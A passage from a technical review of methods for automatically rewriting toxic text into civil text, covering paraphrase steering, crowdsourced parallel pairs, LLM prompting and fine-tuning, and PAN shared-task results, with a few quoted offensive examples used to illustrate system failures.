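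GPT-2 performed as well as DLSM after training on only 200 toxic sentences that the team had rewritten by hand. Its scores were still poor, but DLSM had trained on about 300,000 unpaired sentences, so a human-written pair appears to be far more useful for training than an unpaired sentence.

### What people thought of the rewrites

The annotators rated the three leading systems on 200 sentences, with scores from 0 to 1.

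| System | Style | Content | Fluency | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaGeDi | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| CondBERT | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Mask&Infill | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.27 |

The annotators' ranking matches the automatic scores, with a large gap between the two new systems and Mask&Infill. ParaGeDi and CondBERT have a statistically significant difference only in fluency. CondBERT edits only a few words, yet the annotators found that it preserved no more of the content than ParaGeDi, which can change every word. Replacing one important word badly can evidently lose as much meaning as loosely paraphrasing the whole sentence.

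ParaGeDi's freedom to reword whole sentences helps when the insult is part of the sentence's grammar. One editor wrote "please dont revert my edits without good reasoning just makes you look stupid". ParaGeDi returned "Please do not reverse my edits without a good reason", which drops the insult and tidies the sentence. CondBERT kept the faulty grammar, softened the ending to "makes you look pretty bad" and changed "revert" to "try to do", which garbles the request. But ParaGeDi's freedom also let it change the meaning, as when it turned a "rookie pilot" into someone who has "been a pilot for a while". Only 20% of its rewrites received full marks from all three annotators.

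Dale and colleagues also trained both systems to change the sentiment of restaurant and business reviews. ParaGeDi had the highest J, at 0.52, while CondBERT dropped to 0.34, below two older systems. Human rewrites scored 0.45, lower than ParaGeDi partly because only 81% of them passed the sentiment classifier, compared with 93% of ParaGeDi's. ParaGeDi uses a similar classifier to choose among its candidates, so its style score probably overstates its success.

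ParaGeDi handled subtle insults less well. In tests on prejudiced remarks and hate speech in *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo*, crowdworkers chose MaRCo's rewrite as the less toxic 1.9 times as often as ParaGeDi's. ParaGeDi changed the remark about picking cotton to "Because nobody has time to pick up all the cotton", which keeps the reference to slavery. ParaGeDi also steers with a language model, so MaRCo's use of language models can't fully explain its lead. MaRCo blanks out suspicious words first, which may make it less likely to copy them.

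### Finding detoxified pairs among paraphrases

Translation rarely removes an insult, but a large enough collection of translations contains many cases where it did. Dale and colleagues searched ParaNMT, which pairs 50 million English sentences with English versions that a program translated from Czech. It is the same collection that Krishna and colleagues used to train their paraphraser. The search had three conditions:

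- The similarity of the two sentences had to be between 0.6 and 0.95, which excludes both unrelated sentences and near-copies.
- Their lengths could differ by at most 40%.
- The toxicity classifier's scores for them had to differ by at least 0.5.

About half of the pairs met the first two conditions, and 500,000 met all three. One of these pairs is "Come on, Cal, leave that sh\*t alone" and "come on, Cal, put it down". Sometimes the translation is the toxic version, as when "So he's the Top dog" became "he's the tallest son of a b\*\*\*h". Such pairs are just as useful, because the program can reverse them and train the paraphraser to turn the toxic version into the neutral one.

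When the researchers checked a random sample, about 50% of the pairs were valid. In another 40%, both sentences were toxic or both were harmless, and the remaining 10% were not paraphrases. Some errors came from the classifier, which gave "Murder for hire" a toxicity score of 0.07 and "murder to order" a score of 0.96. The researchers estimated that stricter filtering could produce about 250,000 good pairs.

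Even with this much noise, the pairs helped. The table compares paraphrasers trained on random ParaNMT pairs and on the selected pairs.

| System | Training pairs | Style | Content | Fluency | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphraser alone | random | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Paraphraser alone | selected | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| ParaGeDi | random | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| ParaGeDi | selected | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.54 |

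The selected pairs nearly tripled the plain paraphraser's J, bringing it level with Mask&Infill. Adding steering raised J much further, to 0.54, the best result in the study. The better pairs made ParaGeDi's output less toxic and more fluent but did not improve its content score.

### Steering a large language model

Later systems used the same steering with different models. *ParaGuide* (2023) paraphrases a sentence to weaken its style, then rebuilds it with a diffusion model, which revises the whole text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. At each step, a separate model that measures style steers the text towards the target style.

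*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) cleans training data with a steered large language model. The system, called HSPD, has three stages.

1. A prompt asks Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba, to rewrite a harmful text in acceptable terms. The main experiments use the version with 3 billion parameters.
2. A small toxic model steers the rewriting. This is a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained further on hate speech. The program lowers the scores of tokens that the toxic model prefers more strongly than the large model does.
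3. The program generates three rewrites at each of six temperatures, which are settings for how random the choice of words is. It picks the best of the 18 by giving equal weight to low toxicity and to embedding similarity with the original.

The strength of the steering varies from token to token. If δ measures how far the two models' predictions differ, the strength is

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ)).

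When the two models make similar predictions, δ and α are close to 0 and the scores barely change. If δ is 0.5, α is 0.29. The program then selects up to 29% of the vocabulary, starting with the tokens that the toxic model rates highest relative to the large model, and subtracts α times the absolute value of the toxic model's score from the large model's score. Suppose the large model scores "idiot" at 12 and "person" at 10, and the toxic model scores "idiot" at 10. If only "idiot" is selected, its score falls to 12 − 0.29 × 10 = 9.1, and "person" becomes the likelier word.

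ParaGeDi compares toxic with neutral predictions from the same style model, but HSPD has no neutral counterpart to its toxic model. HSPD may therefore also suppress words that are common in hate speech but not toxic themselves, such as the names of the groups under attack. For example, it rewrote "really noisy black chicks" as "quite noisy chicks", which would fit this explanation, although the large model might have dropped "black" anyway.

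To test the cleaned data, the researchers trained four older language models further on 640 rewritten texts. Each model then wrote 25 continuations of every prompt in a collection of offensive statements about social groups. The table gives the share of prompts for which the Detoxify classifier rated at least one continuation as toxic.

| Model | Untreated | Best earlier method | HSPD |
|---|---|---|---|
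| GPT2-XL | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

These prompts concern gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, which the rewritten texts also covered. The share for GPT2-XL fell from 0.40 to 0.19 on prompts about disability, which the rewritten texts did not cover. The models also lost some quality. GPT2-XL's vocabulary became less varied, and LLaMA2-7B's perplexity rose from 7.5 to 18.4. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, LLaMA2-7B dropped from 40.9% to 38.6%.

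In a simpler setup with GPT2-XL, rewriting with the prompt alone reduced the share of toxic texts only from 0.54 to 0.48. Adding the toxic model reduced it to 0.26. Choosing the best of three rewrites then increased similarity to the original from 0.85 to 0.87, but raised the toxic share slightly, to 0.28.

The benefit of steering depends on the size of the rewriting model. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, adding the toxic model made almost no difference, presumably because the larger model follows the prompt well enough without it. The new steering formula also doesn't always beat earlier ones. On LLaMA2-7B, an older and simpler way of contrasting the two models gave a toxic share of 0.15, slightly lower than any version of HSPD.

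The experiment is also far more limited than the paper's aim of removing toxicity at its source. The four models had already been trained on huge amounts of unfiltered text, and 640 polite examples may have changed their tone more than what they had learned. Detoxify both selected the rewrites and graded the trained models, and no human raters checked whether the rewrites were faithful.

In one published example, HSPD changed a crude complaint about foreigners to "Foreigners just don't bother me, please move on", which reverses the opinion. In another, it changed "the k\*\*es are in charge" to "the Jews have taken control". This removes the slur, but a model trained on the new sentence would still learn the conspiracy theory.

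## Human-written pairs and large language models

Even 200 hand-written pairs had proved useful for training GPT-2, so the next step was to write more. Laugier and colleagues had collected few rewrites from crowdworkers and found the rewrites hard to check. For *ParaDetox*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to check rewrites that others had written.

### Three tasks for the crowd

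The team took 7,000 short toxic sentences each from Wikipedia comments, Reddit and Twitter and gave every sentence to three workers. The work consisted of three separate tasks:

1. A worker rewrites the sentence so that it no longer sounds offensive but means the same, or states that this is impossible.
2. Other workers compare the original with the rewrite and say whether the two mean the same.
3. Others look at the rewrite and say whether it contains insults or swear words.

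A rewrite entered the collection only if it passed both checks. Three to five people answered each checking question, and answers from people who often agreed with the others counted for more. Workers earned money for a rewrite only if it passed, and for answering "I can't rewrite the text" only if somebody else had said the same about that sentence.

Of the 21,000 sentences, 12,610 had at least one acceptable rewrite, and there were 20,437 rewrites in all. The collection cost $811.55, less than seven cents per rewritten sentence, partly because workers earned only two cents for a page of five rewriting tasks.

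Workers made only 1.36 edits per sentence on average. Deleting or replacing a common swear word accounted for 28% of the edits to Reddit sentences and 22% for Twitter, but only 3% for Wikipedia, where fewer of the rewrites passed the checks. Many workers also corrected spelling and punctuation, and some replaced harmless words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms. A model trained on the pairs may learn to make the same changes.

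### What a model learns from the pairs

Logacheva and colleagues trained BART, the encoder-decoder that MaRCo also uses, on 11,939 of the sentences and kept 671 for testing. They trained a second BART on 1,393 pairs from ParaNMT, the collection of machine-translated paraphrases, after crowdworkers checked the pairs in the same way. Language-technology researchers then judged rewrites of 200 test sentences, scoring each rewrite 1 or 0 on style, content and fluency. The last column shows the share of rewrites that scored 1 on all three.

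| System | Automatic J | Style | Content | Fluency | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of listed words | 0.46 | 0.785 | 0.445 | 0.365 | 0.21 |
| CondBERT | 0.62 | 0.935 | 0.250 | 0.615 | 0.15 |
| ParaGeDi | 0.62 | 0.930 | 0.415 | 0.870 | 0.37 |
| BART, checked ParaNMT pairs | 0.55 | 0.750 | 0.705 | 0.960 | 0.50 |
| BART, ParaDetox pairs | 0.68 | 0.830 | 0.925 | 0.960 | 0.76 |

Training on human-written pairs only slightly improves the automatic score over the best systems trained without them, but it doubles the share of rewrites that human judges rate as good. Nearly all of the gain is in preserving content. BART, which was trained on the pairs, left more toxicity in the text than CondBERT or ParaGeDi did.

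One test sentence reads "your types of examples are idiotic". CondBERT replaced "idiotic" with "very interesting", ParaGeDi with "weird", and BART with "not good". Only BART's version keeps the writer's opinion, but a toxicity classifier would accept all three. Unlike unmatched text, the human-written pairs include examples of which civil criticism corresponds to which insult.

The comparison somewhat favours BART because the test sentences came from the same crowdsourcing process as BART's training sentences, and that process had already removed sentences that workers could not rewrite.

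A BART model trained on 1,000 pairs reached an automatic J score of 0.62, level with CondBERT and ParaGeDi. Nobody rated its output by hand, but the result suggested that a small collection of pairs would be enough to start work in another language.

### Pairs in fifteen languages

For PAN 2024, Dementieva and colleagues assembled 1,000 pairs in each of nine languages: Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Ukrainian. Teams could train on 400 pairs per language, and the other 600 were the test set. English and Russian also had much larger training sets from earlier projects. Crowdworkers wrote most of the English, Russian, Spanish and Ukrainian rewrites, while the organisers hired a few native speakers for each of the other languages.

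The organisers limited the 2024 PAN task to texts with vulgar or profane wording and excluded hateful texts that directly insult people or groups. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well systems rewrite contempt expressed in polite words.

The 2025 edition added French, Hebrew, Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), Italian, Japanese and Tatar. Teams got no training pairs in these languages, so their systems had to apply what they had learned from other languages.

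According to the 2025 overview by Dementieva and colleagues, the new references were not all written entirely by people. A single linguist wrote the French ones by hand, because early trials with drafts from language models had biased the annotations. For Hebrew, a language model wrote the first drafts and two people corrected them.

### What current systems take in and put out

Most PAN teams used large language models, fine-tuned multilingual models or both. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. The table shows the main methods and how much each still depends on people.

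| Method | Input | Output | Supervision specific to detoxification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | toxic sentence, instruction | one rewrite | none |
| Instruction with examples | the same, plus a few pairs | one rewrite | the pairs in the prompt |
| Step-by-step prompt | toxic sentence, list of steps | reasoning, then one rewrite | none, or a few pairs |
| Several candidates | any of the above | the best-scoring of several rewrites | toxicity labels behind the scoring model |
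| Fine-tuned model | toxic sentence, often a short command | one rewrite | hundreds or thousands of pairs |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic pairs | the same | one rewrite | toxicity labels and a few pairs |

### Instructions, examples and reasoning

Farid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *HF_Detox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a fixed instruction and three example pairs in the language of the toxic sentence. They also wanted to fine-tune the model, but OpenAI's rules on harmful content did not allow it.

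The step-by-step prompt tells the model to examine the sentence, identify the toxic words, think of a neutral synonym for each, make the replacements, check the result and return it. Nothing else in the sentence may change. This resembles CondBERT's procedure, with a far better model choosing the words, but it is still limited to replacing words. In "Only an idiot would close the library on Saturdays", "idiot" is easy to identify as toxic but has no neutral synonym. A person would recast the sentence, which the prompt forbids.

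It is hard to tell whether reasoning helps, because teams usually changed several things at once. In Dementieva and colleagues' 2025 results, GPT-4 with a plain instruction had a joint score of 0.637 on the nine languages with training pairs. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, scored 0.604 with a step-by-step prompt, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.562 with the same plain instruction as GPT-4. An LLM judge ranked DeepSeek-R1 above GPT-4 but still ranked o3-mini last of the three.

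### Choosing among several rewrites

A system can also generate several rewrites with one model and use other models to select one. The team MetaDetox used step-by-step prompts with examples to have DeepSeek produce rewrites in different styles, then ranked them by their similarity to the original and their toxicity.

Suppose the program multiplies the two scores, and the candidates for the library comment get these invented values:

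| Candidate | Neutral | Similarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a fool would close the library on Saturdays | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| The library is closed on Saturdays | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| It makes no sense to close the library on Saturdays | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The program correctly picks the third. If the model had also written "It makes good sense to close the library on Saturdays", with scores of 0.98 and 0.78, that version would have won with 0.76. Ranking protects well against leftover insults and off-topic rewrites, but poorly against reversed opinions.

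Choosing among candidate rewrites with automatic models can inflate a system's results. SmurfCat, the team with the best automatic score in 2024, chose among its candidates with a toxicity model and a similarity model, and the competition's automatic score measured the same two qualities.

### Fine-tuned multilingual models

SmurfCat's rewrites came from mT0-XL, a multilingual encoder-decoder with 3 billion parameters. The team trained it on the available pairs and on machine translations of them, then applied a method called odds ratio preference optimisation, or ORPO. This method uses two rewrites of the same sentence, a better one y⁺ and a worse one y⁻. If P(y) is the average probability, as a geometric mean, that the model gives to the tokens of a rewrite, its odds are P(y) / (1 − P(y)). ORPO adds the following term to the usual training loss:

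log(1 + odds(y⁻) / odds(y⁺)).

If the better rewrite has a P of 0.20 and the worse one 0.10, their odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and ORPO's penalty term is 0.37. Reducing the worse rewrite's P to 0.05 lowers the term to 0.19. Ordinary training on pairs only shows the model good answers, whereas ORPO also penalises it for assigning a bad answer nearly as high a probability.

The 2025 team ducanhhbtt fine-tuned a larger model, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, using LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The team also added example pairs and reasoning steps to the prompt, so its system combines most of the methods in the table above.

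Fine-tuning can make up for a large difference in model size. Totok, Ermolaev and colleagues (2025), in *Team The Toxinators 2000 at TextDetox CLEF 2025/Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, trained Flan-T5-small, which has fewer than 100 million parameters, on English pairs. It got a joint score of 0.686, while Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters got 0.628 with a prompt. Llama 3's score fell to 0.601 when the team raised its temperature, because more varied wording sometimes brought back offensive expressions.

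### Pairs written by language models

Even 400 human-written pairs per language take time and money. In *SynthDetoxM*, Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) instead had language models write 16,000 pairs, 4,000 each in French, German, Russian and Spanish. They took sentences that people had labelled as toxic in existing datasets and had open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters rewrite each one, guided by ten example pairs.

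To choose the German, Russian and Spanish examples, the team ranked human-written pairs by

1 − (1 − T(x)) / (1 − T(y)) × (1 − similarity),

where T(x) and T(y) are the toxicity of the original and the rewrite. A pair that goes from 0.9 to 0.1 with a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.98. With a similarity of only 0.5 it still scores 0.94, so the formula favours a large drop in toxicity over close wording. French had no such pairs, and people rewrote ten sentences for the purpose.

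Some models refuse to process toxic input, and the team discarded those refusals. It also removed rewrites that cut the toxicity score by less than half, then kept the candidate with the highest product of neutrality and similarity. This product is low for copies of the input, which are not neutral, and for irrelevant answers, which are not similar to the input.

Moskovskiy and colleagues tested the data by training mT0-XL on human or synthetic pairs and scoring it under the 2024 rules. The paper reports the joint scores twice, with different values, so the table gives both.

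| Training pairs per language | German | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 human | 0.446 or 0.383 | 0.344 or 0.335 | 0.472 or 0.434 |
| 400 synthetic | 0.460 or 0.463 | 0.402 or 0.416 | 0.475 or 0.478 |
| 4,000 synthetic | 0.482 or 0.484 | 0.470 or 0.471 | 0.546 or 0.521 |

With equal numbers of pairs, the advantage of synthetic data in Russian is 0.044 in one version and a negligible 0.003 in the other. The advantage is clear in both versions only in Spanish. The full synthetic set beats 400 human pairs in every language, but this shows only that ten times as many machine-written pairs work better than a small human-written set. In GPT-4o's side-by-side comparison of the outputs, the model trained on the full synthetic set also did better, winning 59% of cases against 19% for the model trained on human pairs.

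The model trained on 4,000 synthetic pairs per language also outscored every prompted language model in the comparison, including several that had generated some of the pairs. Filtering explains part of this, because training used only their best outputs. But the filter used the same kinds of toxicity and similarity scores as the evaluation, which gave the synthetic data an advantage over human-written pairs.

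The method did not extend easily to more languages. Voronin, Moskovsky and Sushko (2025), in *nikita.sushko at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, repeated it with newer and larger models, including DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. They kept only 31 pairs in Ukrainian, 17 in Tatar and 1 in Hebrew because the quality was so low. They then trained SmurfCat's finished model further on a mixture of human and synthetic pairs. Its joint score fell from 0.675 to 0.628 on the nine older PAN languages and from 0.572 to 0.512 on the six new ones. Voronin and colleagues suspect that ordinary training on unfiltered data undid some of what the model had learned from ORPO.

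### Results at PAN 2024

Thirty-one teams entered the test phase in 2024, and 17 went on to the human evaluation. The table shows joint scores from the overview by Dementieva and colleagues, averaged over nine languages.

| System | Automatic | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0.608 | 0.851 |
| SomethingAwful: Llama 3 70B with ten examples, mT0-XL for Amharic | 0.431 | 0.774 |
| SmurfCat: fine-tuned mT0-XL | 0.523 | 0.741 |
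| VitalyProtasov: fine-tuned mT0-large | 0.445 | 0.723 |
| nikita.sushko: mT0-XL with added synthetic pairs | 0.465 | 0.712 |
| Team cake: Kimi with examples | 0.316 | 0.654 |
| Deletion | 0.302 | 0.560 |
| Fine-tuned mT5, a baseline | 0.315 | 0.541 |
| Translation into English and back | 0.205 | 0.411 |
| Copying the input | 0.126 | not rated |

Fine-tuned models took the top places in the automatic ranking, but the human judges preferred a prompted one. The automatic and human scores differed most for Team cake, which used Moonshot AI's chatbot Kimi. Its English rewrites scored 0.408 automatically, less than deletion at 0.447. The judges gave them 0.907, the highest score for English, and gave deletion 0.470. That year's fluency measure, chrF1, probably contributed to the gap.

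At least one system beat the human references in Arabic, English, German, Russian and Spanish, but none did in Amharic, Chinese, Hindi or Ukrainian. The judges saw only 100 sentences per language, so Kimi's lead over the English references, 0.907 to 0.885, may be chance. Llama 3's lead in German, 0.889 to 0.715, is less likely to be chance, but it may be due as much to weak references as to good rewriting by Llama 3. No system did well in every language, and Kimi scored just 0.340 in Hindi.

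Translating a sentence into English, detoxifying it with the BART model from ParaDetox and translating it back requires no pairs in other languages, but on average it did worse than deleting words on a list of toxic terms.

### Results at PAN 2025

For 2025, Dementieva and colleagues average the automatic scores and the LLM judge's scores separately for the nine languages with training pairs and the six without.

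| System | Automatic, with pairs | Automatic, without | LLM judge, with pairs | LLM judge, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0.854 | 0.847 | 0.822 | 0.783 |
| ducanhhbtt: fine-tuned Gemma 3 | 0.685 | 0.643 | 0.798 | 0.720 |
| MetaDetox: DeepSeek, several candidates | 0.685 | 0.609 | 0.812 | 0.691 |
| adugeen | 0.670 | 0.623 | 0.775 | 0.722 |
| SmurfCat's mT0 from 2024, a baseline | 0.675 | 0.572 | 0.768 | 0.641 |
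| Farid and colleagues: GPT-4o-mini | 0.636 | 0.578 | 0.768 | 0.718 |
| GPT-4, instruction only | 0.637 | 0.579 | 0.715 | 0.662 |
| Deletion | 0.536 | 0.510 | 0.558 | 0.525 |
| Copying the input | 0.475 | 0.482 | 0.432 | 0.429 |
| Translation into English and back | 0.481 | 0.342 | 0.458 | 0.254 |

On the languages with pairs, the best entry beat the previous year's mT0 by only 0.010 on the automatic score. The gain was larger in the judge's scores, where MetaDetox was 0.044 ahead of mT0. In both rankings, the leading systems are well above deletion and deletion is above copying, but the order near the top differs. Gemma 3 leads both automatic columns. In the judge's ranking, MetaDetox is first on the older languages, and adugeen, the account behind SmurfCat's 2024 entry, is narrowly first on the new ones. The prompted GPT-4o-mini gained most from the switch to the judge. It was slightly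 behind GPT-4 on the new languages in the automatic ranking and came third in the judge's.

No system scored as high as the references in the automatic evaluation, partly because the 2025 rules reward similarity to the references. The judge had no such rule and scored the best systems clearly above the references in English, Hebrew, Russian and Spanish, and marginally above them in French and Ukrainian. The largest gap was in Hebrew, where the best system scored 0.681 and the references 0.528. These scores are evidence that machines now write better rewrites than people only to the extent that the judge can be trusted.

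Every trained or prompted system in the table scored lower on the languages without training pairs, but the missing pairs are not the only cause. GPT-4 received no pairs for either group, and its automatic score still fell by 0.058. mT0 was trained on pairs in the nine older languages, and its score fell by 0.103. Copying and the human references scored almost the same in both groups, so the two averages are fairly comparable. By this rough estimate, a little under half of mT0's drop is due to the lack of pairs, and the rest is because the models handle the newer languages less well.

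### Whether prompting does without parallel data

A language model that follows a plain instruction appears to meet the old goal of rewriting toxic text without parallel data, since nobody has to write pairs of toxic and neutral sentences for it.

On the automatic score, GPT-4 prompted with an instruction got 0.780 in French and 0.742 in Italian, where the best systems got 0.802 and 0.784. A developer can therefore have a decent French detoxifier without collecting any French pairs. But GPT-4 scored only 0.468 in Tatar and 0.333 in Hinglish, below the 0.510 and 0.419 for copying the input unchanged. The judge rated GPT-4 slightly above copying in Tatar and well above it in Hinglish.

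Prompting is a less convincing answer to the original research question. The older systems had to learn how civil sentences differ from toxic ones using two unmatched collections of text. A modern chatbot has trained on many examples of people following instructions, including requests to rephrase text, and people have also rated its answers. Its training data may even contain published detoxification pairs. Prompting therefore still relies on supervision, but that supervision is more general and harder to trace. Most of the successful prompted systems also use some pairs as examples, and those that rank candidates need a toxicity classifier, which requires labels.

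### Tatar and the models of 2026

PAN did not repeat the task in 2026 because the organisers wanted time to analyse the lessons of the earlier editions, according to *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026). Newer models therefore have no shared ranking, but work on Tatar offers a comparison for one low-resource language.

The best Tatar system at PAN 2025 was also one of the simplest. Totok and colleagues removed listed toxic words before passing the sentence to mT0, which raised the automatic score from 0.580 to 0.617. The judge also ranked their Tatar output first. Gemma 3, the overall leader, scored only 0.556.

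*The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* describes a 2026 system that borrows its pairs from Russian. It works in four steps:

1. The researchers train a translation model further on Russian and Tatar sentences.
2. The model translates Russian detoxification pairs into Tatar. The researchers discard a pair if either translation has a similarity below 0.7 to its Russian original, which leaves 38,380 pairs.
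3. They train three versions of mT0-XL on different portions of these pairs.
4. Each version writes 60 rewrites of a toxic sentence, and a program picks the one of the 180 with the best combination of neutrality and similarity to the original.

The table shows the results on the 701 newly collected Tatar sentences.

| System | Style | Content | Fluency | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.896 | 0.854 |
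| Tatoxa | 0.970 | 0.858 | 0.807 | 0.680 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.916 | 0.860 | 0.825 | 0.660 |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 0.897 | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.933 | 0.812 | 0.836 | 0.642 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.780 | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.589 |
| Deletion | 0.800 | 0.895 | 0.815 | 0.585 |
| mT0 without the Tatar training | 0.742 | 0.870 | 0.823 | 0.537 |

Tatoxa leads Claude by 0.020, entirely because of its higher style score. It appears to select its rewrites with the same toxicity classifier and similarity model that produce the final scores, which could account for a lead of this size. Its fluency, which is not used in the selection, is the lowest in the table. On the PAN test set, its lead over the best commercial model was larger, at 0.059. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

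The comparison with mT0 is more informative because Tatoxa is built on the same kind of model and scores 0.143 higher. Translated pairs probably account for much of this gain, although choosing from 180 candidates must have helped too.

Russian pairs did not help with Tatar unless they were translated. The researchers trained mT0 on 400 pairs from one language at a time and tested it on Tatar. Tatar pairs gave a score of 0.560 and French pairs 0.557, but Russian pairs lowered the score to 0.490, even though Tatar speakers borrow many of their swear words from Russian. The researchers suggest that earlier training, mostly on Russian, had made the model resistant to further change in that language. Adding Russian pairs helped only up to about 5,000, and then the scores levelled off or fell.

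## The trade-off between removing offence and preserving content

In the Tatar comparison, DeepSeek V3.2 preserved the most content but left the second most toxicity. Tatoxa removed the most toxicity but preserved less content than DeepSeek. This trade-off can have two causes. A model may be too weak to remove an insult without damaging the words around it, as when Mask&Infill produced "can someone please fix that compelling?" Better models can overcome that problem. But contempt can also be part of what the writer means, and then even a perfect editor would lose some meaning by removing the offence.

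### Taking systems apart

*Detoxification for LLM* states that strong controls can harm meaning or fluency, while weak ones can leave subtle toxicity in place. Researchers can see this trade-off in ablations, where they remove one component of a system and score it again. Melnyk and colleagues ran three ablations on their Twitter data in *Fighting Offensive Language on Social Media* (2018).

| Version of the 2018 model | Style accuracy | Content preservation | Perplexity |
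|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.6% | 0.947 | 163 |
| Without attention | 99.9% | 0.939 | 197 |
| Without back-transfer | 97.1% | 0.938 | 258 |
| Without either | 100% | 0.876 | 752 |

Attention lets the decoder copy individual words, and the back-transfer loss penalises rewrites from which the model can't recover the original. With either one, content preservation stays at about 0.94. With neither, little keeps the decoder close to the original sentence, so every rewrite passes the classifier but much of the content is lost. Content preservation is then 0.876, which is poor, since even the older cross-alignment system reached 0.891 on the same tweets.

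Removing only back-transfer worsens all three scores, including style accuracy. Back-transfer therefore makes the model better at both removing offence and preserving content, rather than just trading civility for content.

Dale and colleagues tested their two systems in the same way on toxic Wikipedia comments. The table shows the most informative results.

| System | Change | Style | Content | Fluency | J |
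|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaGeDi | none | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| ParaGeDi | no choice of the least toxic candidate | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| ParaGeDi | no extra style strength (*w* = 1) | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| ParaGeDi | no generative loss in training | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| ParaGeDi | no cap on the neutral probability | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| CondBERT | none | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
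| CondBERT | toxic words blanked out | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| CondBERT | one-word substitutes only | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| CondBERT | no penalty for toxic substitutes | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.33 |

Without its penalty, CondBERT often replaces one insult with another, which keeps the similarity high and the sentence fluent. With ParaGeDi, each successive gain in style accuracy comes with a larger loss of content. The plain paraphraser, without steering, has a style accuracy of 0.15 and a content score of 0.90. Steering at *w* = 1 raises style accuracy by 0.41 and lowers the content score by 0.10. The complete system raises style accuracy by another 0.39 and lowers the content score by another 0.14. Removing the cap then raises style accuracy by only 0.04 and lowers the content score by a further 0.31.

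These steps change different settings, so their results aren't points on a single curve. Most of the content lost in the last step was unrelated to insults, because without the cap the system also tends to replace accurate words with pleasant ones.

### What the joint score hides

J barely reflects some of these differences because it multiplies success rates, and a small relative drop in a high success rate can more than double the failures. When ParaGeDi no longer picks the least toxic of its ten candidates, style accuracy falls by 8% in relative terms, while content and fluency together rise by about 7%, so J stays at 0.50. But the number of toxic rewrites per hundred rises from 5 to 13.

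Two versions of ParaGeDi have almost the same J, 0.38 and 0.37, but different faults. One version's output is fluent, but 44% of its sentences are still toxic. The other removes more toxicity but produces bad English. The version that leaves 44% toxic also scores well above a third version, without a cap, which almost never leaves an insult but loses most of the meaning. That ranking makes sense if a person will check each suggestion, but much less if the software posts the rewrites unchecked.

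The choice of training data can also move a system along the trade-off. Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *DetoxLLM*, trained BART on pairs written by ChatGPT and compared it with the BART trained on the human-written ParaDetox pairs. On text from websites that neither model had seen in training, the results were as follows:

| Training pairs for BART | Style | Content | Fluency | J |
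|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| ChatGPT | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.58 |

The second model is clearly better by J, although its content score is 0.16 lower. Khondaker and colleagues attribute the difference in content scores to the ParaDetox pairs, which often just delete a strong word. They also deliberately included some civil versions that did not keep the meaning in their own training data, because some toxic texts have no faithful civil version.

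Better data can also improve one score without lowering the other, as the selected paraphrase pairs did for ParaGeDi. Part of the technical trade-off therefore disappears as models and data improve.

### Texts that have no civil version

Several teams have recorded how many toxic texts people managed to rewrite.

| Texts | Who rewrote them | Considered | Rewritten | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English news comments | crowdworkers | 2,500 answers | 427 | 17% |
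| English sentences for ParaDetox | crowdworkers, with checks | 21,000 | 12,610 | 60% |
| Japanese forum posts | one native speaker | 3,488 | 600 | 17% |
| Tatar social media posts | two native speakers | 1,004 | 600 | 60% |
| Chinese posts and dialogues | three native speakers, starting from model drafts | 5,132 | 1,567 | 31% |

None of these shares measures how much toxic text is impossible to rewrite. The 17% for English news comments is a share of answers, not comments. Laugier and colleagues asked five people about each of 500 comments, and the 427 usable answers could have come from as few as 86 comments or as many as 427. Between 17% and 85% of the comments therefore had at least one usable rewrite. Laugier and colleagues consider comments made up entirely of insults, threats or attacks on someone's identity impossible to rewrite, but they also blame poor crowd work. The 60% for ParaDetox,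 where workers had to pass checks to be paid, suggests that poor work was a large part of the problem, although its sentences came from other sources.

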